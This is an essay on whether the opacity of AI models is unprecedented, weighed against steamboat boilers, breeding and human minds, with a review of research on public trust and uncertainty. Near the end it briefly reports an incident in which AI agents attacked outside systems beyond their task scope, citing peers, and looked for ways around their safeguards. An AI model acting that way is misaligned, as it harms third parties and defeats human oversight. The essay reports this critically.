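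Support also falls when the plant would be local. In Gallup (2026), 45 per cent of Americans favoured building a nuclear plant in their own area and 53 per cent opposed it. Support was almost the same among college graduates (47 per cent) and people who had not gone beyond high school (45 per cent), but it differed greatly between men (60 per cent) and women (31 per cent). Gallup found that even more Americans, seven in ten, would oppose an AI data centre in their area. Their opposition probably has more to do with electricity, water and noise than with the fact that nobody can explain the models inside.

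## The claim that this lack of understanding is unprecedented

In April 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the lack of understanding of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He was partly right, since nobody can say what each weight in a language model is for, while the engineers who designed the Three Mile Island reactor could explain the purpose of every valve. But livestock breeders also worked with things they could not explain, and Congress regulated steam boilers while engineers were still arguing about why they exploded.

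Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers cannot say in any detail why it chose certain words or made a mistake. He compares training a model to growing a plant, where a gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

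In a footnote, Amodei lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including snowflakes, economies and the development of the brain. So he accepts that this kind of ignorance is common and claims only that it is new in a technology.

### What other developers have said

The claim is older than Amodei's essay. In 2017 the journalist Will Knight wrote in MIT Technology Review that people had never built machines that worked in ways their creators did not understand. The heads of the largest AI companies have since made several similar statements, but these statements were not all about the same thing.

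In an interview that CBS broadcast in April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that people in the field call AI systems a "black box" because they can't quite tell why a system said a particular thing or got it wrong. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the interviewer then asked why Google had released such a system. Pichai replied that he didn't think people fully understood the human mind either.

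The same broadcast showed how easily people confuse not knowing what a model was trained on with not understanding how it works. The narrator said that a Google program had adapted to Bengali without being trained to know it. AIwire (2023) reports that the linguist Emily Bender asked how anyone could test the claim that the program could translate "all of Bengali", and that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell thought Google had most likely trained it on Bengali text. Google's paper on PaLM, one of its main language models at the time, lists Bengali among the languages in the training data. It is still interesting that a model can learn to translate a language from a tiny share of its training text. But Google could find out whether the model had seen any Bengali by checking its records, without interpreting the model's weights.

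In May 2024, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said that the company had not solved interpretability, the problem of explaining how its models work internally (Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*, 2024). Thompson asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman answered that nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron either, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

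By September 2026 OpenAI sounded less sure about behaviour too. Pachocki, who like Amodei describes AI as grown, writes that researchers can explain small mechanisms inside a model but, as with the brain, cannot describe its overall action in a way they can fully understand. He adds that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable a model is. A few days earlier, Altman had told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

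That same week, Altman wrote that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". This is a much more ordinary admission than saying that no one understands how the technology works. Engineers in 1900, for example, understood the petrol engine well but did not foresee the suburbs. But TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quoted the remark under a headline about a model that people may never fully understand.

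*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) makes the bolder claim that leading companies have never before created whole divisions to understand what they had made. But drug companies employ many pharmacologists to find out how their products act. General Electric's research laboratory hired the chemist Irving Langmuir in 1909, and he investigated why the company's light bulbs turned black inside. Engineers blamed traces of gas left in the bulb, but Langmuir found that the tungsten filament was evaporating and that adding a suitable gas slowed the evaporation.

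### The best case for the claim

Nobody has a reason for any particular weight in a neural network. The makers of nearly every other machine in the history of engineering chose its parts and could give a reason for each, even if they misunderstood the materials, the physics or the ways it could fail. Langmuir did not have to work out what the filament was for, because the bulb's makers had put it there to glow. Even Boeing's engineers had a reason for every rule in MCAS.

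Supporters of the claim have a good answer to the apparent counterexample of medicines, which is that people find medicines more than they build them. Chemists do build some drugs, such as propofol, but they know the structure of the molecule they have made. They can't explain how it acts on the human body, which nobody designed. With a language model, developers can't explain the product they have built.

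If this argument is sound, it applies to neural networks in general. By the late 1990s, banks were using networks developed at Bell Labs to read perhaps a tenth of the cheques written in the United States, and nobody had designed those networks' weights either. Few people worried, because the networks did only one task and banks could count the errors.

### Why boilers exploded

Steam boilers are a better test than medicines because people built them. In the 1810s, steamboats began to open up the Mississippi and Ohio rivers. Most had high-pressure engines, which were cheap, powerful and crude. The first deadly explosion came in 1816. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats blew up on western rivers over the next three decades, and 45 in the rest of the country. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites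 an estimate that explosions killed some 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

Engineers knew what a steam boiler's firebox, pump and safety valve were for, but they disagreed about why a boiler that had worked for months would suddenly burst. Some thought hot metal split the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that when the water ran low and the metal overheated, any fresh water turned instantly into steam with enormous force. Many men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

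In February 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate such accidents. Ingham agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, about $1,500 for experiments. Historians usually count this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

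The institute's team, under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache, built a small glass boiler to watch the water inside, and an iron one three feet long. When they injected water into a boiler full of hot steam, the pressure fell, and adding more water lowered it further. They found that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In a quarry outside the city, they burst test boilers by raising the pressure gradually, which showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden jump in pressure. A second group heated samples of iron and copper and measured how much strength they lost.

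The team also tested a safety device that French law required, a plug of metal alloy that was supposed to melt and give warning when a boiler got too hot. They found that steam pressure squeezed some ingredients out of the alloy, so the rest no longer melted at the right temperature. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube that protected it from the pressure but still let heat through.

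The work took almost seven years and disproved several theories, but few steamboat men read about it. The institute published its main report in its journal and printed 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. Strange theories still survived, and *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection of old trade literature, includes an 1872 magazine article against "explosive electricity".

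### Two steamboat laws

The U.S. Congress ignored the institute's recommendations until April 1838, when the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The law it passed that summer barred inspectors from having a financial interest in making boilers or engines. But boat owners paid the inspectors $5 per inspection, the law set no criteria for passing, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. According to a document printed for Congress soon afterwards, the law fell far short, and there were 41 accidents on western waters in 1839 alone.

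The second law, in 1852, was much stricter. It set up the Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case, so that crews could not tamper with it. Every year, inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack during the test without exploding. Inspectors could carry out this test whether or not they believed that hydrogen or electricity caused explosions.

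Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on western steamboats each year, which makes it possible to compare the risk over time. The table gives averages of their yearly rates.

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 4.8 | 34 |
| 1832–38 | 2.1 | 23 |
| 1839–45 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1846–52 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

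The rate of explosions halved after the 1838 law, but it had already more than halved in the years before. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, they found no sign that the first law had any effect. They did find an effect from the second law. In their main model, explosions per mile after 1852 were about 65 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been (e^(−1.05) ≈ 0.35). But they had only eight years of data after that law, and something else may have changed at about the same time, so the law may not explain the whole reduction.

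Much of the earlier improvement came from craftsmen. Steamboats tended to explode at or near the dock, because the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the flames weakened the exposed metal. Shortly before 1852, owners widely adopted a separate pump that kept running while the boat was docked. Steamboat men already knew that explosions tended to happen when the water was low, though they did not know why.

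Leveson gives a gloomier account in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, using boilers as an example of technology running ahead of science. She writes that attempts to add safety devices failed because engineers didn't understand what went on inside a boiler, and that accident rates fell rapidly only once they understood this, well after the middle of the century. The steamboat figures don't fit this account well, because travel became much safer while people were still confused about the causes.

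She has a point about some of the devices, though. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) studies the Evans safety guard, a melting-alloy device that the Treasury introduced on the rivers under the 1852 law. He treats the guard as a failure of scientific technology because its use was so controversial.

### From steamboats to boiler codes

Boiler explosions were eventually explained by stress in the boiler wall, not by an exotic gas. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the wall. A typical western boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron. At 110 pounds per square inch, the most the 1852 law allowed, the stress was 110 × 21/0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. If the iron could bear 50,000 pounds per square inch, and a riveted seam was about 56 per cent as strong as the plate, a new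 boiler could take roughly three times that stress. Overheating or corrosion that removed two-thirds of its strength would let it burst at its everyday pressure.

The violence of boiler explosions puzzled people most. In 1860 the engineer Zerah Colburn explained that the water in a working boiler is far above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. When the shell tears, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam at once.

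Knowing this did not make boilers safe, because people still had to build and maintain them properly. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions*, from 1869, blamed most accidents on carelessness and mismanagement. The federal law covered steamboats but not factories, and *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says that no state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century. An insurer counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897.

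In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to ASME, 58 people died and 117 were injured. Massachusetts then wrote detailed rules for boilers, and in 1915 ASME published a 114-page national code. The code generally required new boilers to withstand five times their working pressure, compared with about three times for the old steamboat boilers. By then engineers had understood the main causes of boiler explosions for decades.

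Boilers are therefore a counterexample to a broad version of Amodei's claim. An industry sold and ran a dangerous machine for decades without knowing why it failed, and the government regulated it, eventually with some success. But boilers are not a counterexample to the narrower claim that earlier makers knew what their parts were for.

Steam engineers also had the advantage of studying a technology that changed more slowly than AI. The western steamboat engine had more or less reached its final form by the end of the 1830s, so the results of a seven-year study stayed useful for a long time. A seven-year study of GPT-3 begun at its release in 2020 would still be unfinished, and OpenAI has already released GPT-6. Amodei calls this a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

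### Breeds and crops

Breeders are arguably an even better precedent, because they made useful things whose inner parts they did not design. In eighteenth-century England, Robert Bakewell bred sheep that fattened quickly, and hired out his rams for large sums. He chose which animals would mate, looked at the offspring and repeated the process, knowing nothing about genes. Darwin wrote in 1859 that the laws of inheritance were quite unknown, and his own later theory was wrong. Gregor Mendel published the basic rules in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900.

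Training a neural network resembles selective breeding in that both keep whatever improves a measured result, and both can bring in something nobody asked for. In the twentieth century, breeders who selected pigs for lean meat unknowingly spread a gene variant that made the animals more muscular but also liable to die suddenly under stress. At first the breeders tested behaviour, giving young pigs the anaesthetic halothane and rejecting those that went rigid. This missed most of the animals that carried only one copy of the variant. In 1991 researchers identified the mutation, and a DNA test could then find those carriers too.

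New crops can surprise people too. American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 because it made excellent crisps, but withdrew it within a few years after it was found to contain unusually high levels of a natural toxin.

One objection to comparing breeding with AI is that a breed is not a technology, though American law has allowed patents on new plant varieties since 1930. A more convincing objection is that breeders modify an organism that already works and that people have known for thousands of years. The Lenape potato could poison people, but other potatoes sometimes do too, so the danger was of a familiar kind. AI developers start from random weights, and they can't always say in advance what the finished model will be able to do, including whether it could break into a computer.

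In another respect, AI developers are better off than Bakewell was. They can read every weight, change any of them and run the model again, whereas he couldn't see what he was selecting. Amodei's comparison with growing a plant is therefore a good one, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "unprecedented".

### Human minds

Pichai and Altman both answered worries about opacity by pointing to the human mind. This comparison doesn't answer Amodei, because no company designs human minds and sells them. It is a better reply to the idea that people should never rely on something they can't explain, since airlines employ pilots and banks employ clerks without knowing what their neurons are doing.

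Altman added that one can ask people to explain their thinking, but their explanations can be as unreliable as a model's. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the right. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position.

People trust one another for more reasons than the explanations they give. They share a biology and long experience of one another, and they have created licences, audits and punishments for the cases where trust fails. Pilots, for example, pass medical examinations and fly for many hours under supervision. If a loan clerk misjudges certain borrowers, colleagues may not make the same mistake, but every copy of a language model has the same blind spots.

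It is also unclear how much people's experience with each other applies to AI. Later in the 2024 interview, Altman told Digital Watch's audience in Geneva that it is a mistake to assume these systems think like people, and that he tries to see them as "an alien intelligence". If he is right, the way people get by without understanding each other's brains is a poor guide to getting by without understanding a model. Pachocki reaches roughly the same conclusion, writing that nobody can assume AI follows human principles by default.

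### The part that is new

Before neural networks, people had built many machines they understood poorly, and had bred plants and animals whose workings they did not understand at all. But neural networks were the first manufactured machines whose working parts nobody had designed and nobody could explain. Large language models are the first of these machines that people use for almost anything, and their makers replace them within months.

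This makes AI harder to investigate than earlier technologies, but it does not make AI more dangerous. Steamboat builders could name every part of a boiler, and their boilers still killed thousands of people. VandeHei and Allen report that after the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators had so much evidence that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable. Bache did not have to depend on the technology he was investigating to analyze his evidence.

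### Mystery and responsibility

Several critics think that talk of incomprehensible machines does harm even where it is accurate. In 2018 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll attacked what he called the fallacy of inscrutability. He argued that people build or operate every system for some purpose, so others can ask what its makers assumed, how they tested it and whether it does its job. If nobody understands a system well enough for the task, Kroll would call using it malpractice by the person in charge.

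Much of Kroll's argument is right. People can ask why OpenAI's test models could reach the internet, or why warnings in May did not reach the people who needed them, without interpreting the models' weights. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, since "does it do its job?" has no clear answer when the job could be anything. Kroll and Amodei are also discussing different things, because people can hold a company to account for a system as a whole even if they can't say why the model inside it gave a particular answer.

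Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford argued in 2020 that people describe deep learning as magical and beyond present science, but also as extremely accurate, a combination they called "enchanted determinism". It lets a company take credit for what a system gets right and treat its harms as nobody's fault. Pachocki uses the kind of language they object to in the title of his essay, *An Alien Mind*, and in his prediction that some agents "will be pursuing their own objectives", which leaves out the people who trained and released them. However, he also asks for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors or governments would enforce, which suggests that he isn't trying to avoid blame.

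In a post published at about the same time as Pachocki's, OpenAI said that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Some of the opacity that outsiders face is also deliberate. Pachocki explains that OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to avoid pressure to train that reasoning to look acceptable, and partly to stop others from using it to train rival models.

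The steamboat laws show that owners can be held liable for a failure even when nobody understands its cause. The 1838 law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, so an injured passenger did not have to explain why the boiler had burst. The rule achieved little, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages, and Congress dropped it in 1852 at the owners' request.

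In the same month as Amodei's essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to spread over decades, and they reject the idea that it is a separate species. They think people can control it largely by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. On this view, not knowing what a model's weights do is mainly a reason to restrict its uses and prepare for its failures.

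Amodei agrees with part of this. He writes that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical tasks because they cannot put firm limits on its mistakes, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect with a normal technology. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune. So people were still supervising much of the work, though many of those tasks had needed no help.

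The Hugging Face incident fits this account less well. VandeHei and Allen quote reasoning in which one agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then concluded that it should continue because the task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". Most of the remedies were conventional, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents looked for ways around their safeguards, which a boiler cannot do.

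### Is it marketing?

A simpler suspicion is that companies call their products mysterious to help sell them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* describes the timing of Pachocki's warning as a little suspect. Cheaper rivals were putting pressure on OpenAI's prices, a stock market listing was in prospect, and new laws could slow its competitors. Amodei had commercial reasons too. His essay says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" with customers who need explanations, and he uses the lack of understanding to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China.

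The admission also has a commercial drawback. Amodei points out that a lender may not be able to use a model legally for mortgage decisions if nobody can explain the results. A motive can explain why a company makes a statement, how often and in what words, but the statement can still be true.

The Spanish technology site Xataka answers the suspicion with the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he says much the same as Amodei. Later that year he told CBS that designing the learning algorithm was a bit like designing the principle of evolution, and that nobody understands exactly how the resulting networks do what they do. Hinton is not quite as disinterested as Xataka suggests, since he was an early investor in Cohere, which sells language models. The other person Xataka cites,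 Chris Olah, co-founded Anthropic.

Bau, at Northeastern University, and the philosophers Stein and Raidl describe the same difficulty, and they are better witnesses because they don't sell chatbots. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, told VandeHei and Allen that developers can't design a model's specific behaviours as they can with traditional software, and are "sort of growing it".

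AIwire reports that even Mitchell, who accused Google of making its Bengali result look like magic, suspected that the company did not understand how its system worked and had an incentive not to find out. She did not think it was hiding a full explanation.

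## How people react when told a system is not understood

When a company says that nobody fully understands its models, most people cannot check the claim. They have to judge how much the opacity matters and whether the company deserves credit for mentioning it. Psychologists have studied several parts of this reaction, usually by asking people about imaginary systems. The answers depend heavily on what else people know about the system.

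### Accuracy against explanation

People generally say they want AI whose decisions can be explained. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) questioned 2,475 people in the United States and Britain across seven studies. In one, 170 people read about 20 uses of AI and rated, from 1 to 5, how much it mattered that each system's decisions had a non-technical explanation, even if the system was accurate. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not clearly differ between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. The average rating was 3.70 in a sample chosen to resemble the American population and 3.68 in one chosen to resemble the British population.

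The researchers then varied the details of five uses, such as allocating flu vaccines, in a study of 84 people. Participants cared more about explanations when the stakes were high (d = 0.33) and when resources were scarce (d = 0.19). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

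But in two further studies, of 112 and 1,344 Americans, people leaned towards accuracy on average when they had to trade it off against explainability. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. They leaned slightly further towards accuracy when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made people want explanations in the earlier study.

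People leaned only mildly towards accuracy. Going by the reported statistics, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, so many people must have preferred the explanation. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were 0.06 and 0.03, which Nussberger and colleagues call extremely small. The slider also offered an odd choice, since an AI that is not at all accurate is useless even if it can be explained well. The instructions defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which the researchers concede may have made it more attractive.

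Two citizens' juries gave people more realistic options and more time. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry each spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing AI (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). The jurors resembled England's population in age, sex and several other respects. They compared three systems in four situations and voted for the one they would choose.

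| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The medical votes are consistent with London's argument that accuracy should come before explanation in medicine. One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Jurors who wanted explanations said these could help people learn from a decision and help others find biases in the system.

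High stakes alone don't explain the pattern, because a mistake in criminal justice can also ruin a life. Jurors seem to have considered what the person affected could do with an explanation. Rejected job applicants can use one to improve their applications or complain of unfairness, while stroke patients mainly need the right treatment. The slider studies did not include criminal justice, which may be why they found that people preferred accuracy overall. With only 36 jurors, the exact numbers mean little. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle system, while those in Manchester split equally among all three.

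An explanation can also show who is responsible. Nussberger and colleagues describe a plan for distributing covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. People should therefore check whether a system is really opaque before accepting opacity for the sake of accuracy.

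Both groups of researchers told participants how accurate each system was. A company that admits it does not understand a language model usually cannot offer the same assurance, because it does not know how well the model will do in untested situations. These studies therefore show how people weigh opacity against a known benefit, and probably understate how much opacity would bother people who had to guess at the benefit.

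People's behavior may also differ from their stated views. Nussberger and colleagues cite a low-stakes experiment in which participants avoided relying on a program that recommended jokes when it seemed opaque to them, even though they knew it was more accurate than human recommenders.

### Judges and doctors as black boxes

Nobody fully understands the human mind either, as Altman and Pichai said, but most people do not seem to feel this lack of understanding. In 2013 a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years, partly because a commercial program had rated him as likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the program's secrecy kept him from learning how it had reached that rating. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner point out in *The Human Black-Box* (2022) that judges also assess defendants every day without explaining how, and that this causes much less concern.

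People believe they understand how everyday devices work until someone asks them to explain the workings in detail, and then their confidence drops. Bonezzi and colleagues base their explanation on this illusion, which psychologists already knew about. They tested whether it extends to decisions in three experiments with about 400 Americans each. Some participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes decisions. Others rated their understanding of an algorithm that does the same job. Half of each group first had to explain the process in writing.

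| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People thought they understood the humans much better than the algorithms, but most of this difference disappeared after they tried to explain either. For the judge, the gap shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19.

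Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection, in which people imagine how they would decide and assume that a judge does much the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that assessing a defendant is easy for ordinary people and others that it is very difficult. Those told it was easy lost 1.38 points of confidence in their understanding of the judge when they tried to explain the process. Those told it was difficult lost only 0.48, because they had claimed to understand less at the start. What participants were told made no clear difference to how they rated the algorithm. In another experiment, the illusion was similarly reduced when participants thought about how they differed from a radiologist.

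*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people in which the illusion also made participants more reluctant to rely on an algorithm than on a doctor. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked made people as willing to use it as the doctor in one experiment, and roughly halved the difference in another.

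The researchers also placed Google ads for an app that checks moles for skin cancer. The ads appeared 14,013 times. One said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and people clicked on it 3.3 per cent of the time. The other said that the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, and people clicked on it 6.4 per cent of the time. This is useful evidence of real behaviour, but Google's software helps decide who sees which ad, so the two audiences may have differed.

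But these explanations gave little detail. One was a diagram of an algorithm comparing a photograph with a library of harmless and cancerous moles. It doesn't show how the algorithm judges similarity, which nobody can fully explain in a neural network. People felt that they understood the system better and became more willing to use it, although it was as opaque as before. A company could get much the same benefit from a simple picture of how a chatbot works while still truthfully saying that it cannot explain the chatbot's answers.

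### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. One might expect the opposite if feeling that they understand AI makes people more willing to use it. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about it.

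One paper compares 27 countries and reports six studies of individuals. In one of these studies, 234 American students took a 25-question test on AI and said how far they would rely on a chatbot to write four assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it at all to handing in its work unchanged. Their answers averaged half a point lower for every ten additional correct answers on the test. In a study of 401 adults, those who scored lower on another test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

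People who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they rated it as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. According to Tully and colleagues, they were drawn to AI because it seemed magical and filled them with awe when it did things that appear to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour. But in an experiment with 1,006 people, those who knew more were keener to use AI for tasks that seem to need only logic or calculation.

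The relationship is also weak. The reported statistics imply that test scores accounted for about 10 per cent of the differences between people in one study and half of one per cent in another. Nobody assigned people at random to learn about AI, so something else associated with knowledge may explain the relationship. Still, the studies make it harder to assume that mystery always deters people. Campolo and Crawford objected to companies describing deep learning as magical, but this may be effective marketing to people who know little about AI.

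Tully and colleagues did not test whether an admission of ignorance by a system's makers has the same effect. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works may assume that its makers do, much as airline passengers assume that engineers understand the flight software. Learning that the makers don't know either could make the chatbot seem more magical or remove the main reason for feeling safe.

Reading about AI does not necessarily make people trust it. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, randomly assigned 1,491 Americans to read three short news excerpts about advances in either AI or other science. Both groups read about language, medicine and personal relationships. People trusted the AI advances less than the other advances in all three areas, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in relationships.

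Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* also estimates how much of each gap in trust was associated with differences in fear, excitement, perceived benefit to society and the feeling of having understood the advance. Together these accounted for 90 per cent of the gap in medicine, 64 per cent in relationships and 46 per cent in language. The feeling of understanding mattered less than emotions and perceived benefit. In medicine, people trusted the AI advance less mainly because they felt less excited about it.

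The two sets of excerpts differed in more than the presence of AI. In the excerpts on language, for example, one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn to speak, so some of the difference in trust may come from readers' preference for babies. But the finding that emotions mattered more than understanding fits the work on nuclear power, where dread predicted people's judgments of risk better than how unknown the risk seemed to them did.

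### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

The closest research on how people react to an admission of ignorance comes from statistics. Officials often worry that people will stop trusting a figure, or the office that published it, if they learn how uncertain it is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

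In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. In the unemployment text, some saw only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third version replaced the range with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated the number and the people who wrote the report. The table gives the average effects across all four online experiments, measured by d, compared with giving no uncertainty.

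| What people rated | Effect of a numerical range | Effect of an explicit statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made people see that the number was uncertain but only slightly reduced their trust in it, and it had no detectable effect on their trust in the source. The statement in words reduced both kinds of trust more. It made the number seem twice as uncertain as the range did, but trust in the number fell nearly four times as much, so the greater perceived uncertainty does not fully explain the loss of trust. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range offers some precision, while vague words leave people to imagine how large the error might be.

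In an experiment with eight versions of a news story, adding a range after an estimate did not clearly reduce trust in the figure, but adding "±99,000" did. Calling the figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers did not take the word to mean that the figure was uncertain.

In another of the experiments, some participants saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width had no clear effect on how uncertain they thought the figure was. A range may therefore reassure people partly because they cannot tell whether it is wide or narrow, which would be a poor reason to trust a company's figures.

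The BBC experiment, in October 2019, used a real story about unemployment. Readers who saw a rate of 3.9 per cent with a range from 3.7 to 4.1 considered it less certain than readers who saw no range did, but trusted it just as much. The 1,531 respondents had chosen to take part, and most already trusted the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a later survey experiment on covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

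People can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is near zero. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies from the 1990s in which people read environmental health risks given as ranges. Between 25 and 49 per cent took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

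Developers' admissions are more like the verbal statement of uncertainty than the numerical range. Amodei writes that nobody can say in detail why a model chose one word over another, but this gives readers no way to tell how wrong its answers might be. The statistics experiments suggest he would lose less trust if he added numbers, such as how often the model makes a serious mistake on a specified kind of task and how uncertain that rate is.

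The comparison with a statistician who gives a range is limited, because the range describes uncertainty about one figure, while a developer is admitting to a gap in the knowledge behind the whole product. There is also no accepted unit for how well anyone understands a neural network, as the dispute over Cammarata's percentages showed. A developer could produce a reassuring number anyway, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experience with the Reactor Safety Study shows the danger of publishing a figure and later having to withdraw it.

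### Candour about vaccines

Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments, published in 2021, in which Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues varied what people read about a Covid-19 vaccine. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danish and half American. Openness about the vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did no better at persuading people to accept the vaccine, and it lowered trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

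A British trial in April 2021 compared messages meant to persuade people to get a covid-19 vaccine with messages that explained its benefits, its risks and the quality of the evidence. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the balanced messages seemed no less trustworthy overall. People who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy.

If people react to AI in the same way, hearing a company admit that it doesn't understand its chatbot could make them more cautious about using it but improve their opinion of the company. Researchers who asked only whether people "trust AI" might miss both effects, because the two would partly cancel out.

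AI companies may get less credit for candor than health authorities did. A public health agency that describes a vaccine's drawbacks is weakening the case for its own advice, so people have some reason to think it honest. An AI company that admits ignorance also seems to speak against its interest, but listeners may suspect a commercial motive. Vaccine side effects also have known symptoms and usually a rough frequency, while "we don't know how it works" doesn't identify a particular harm or how likely it is.

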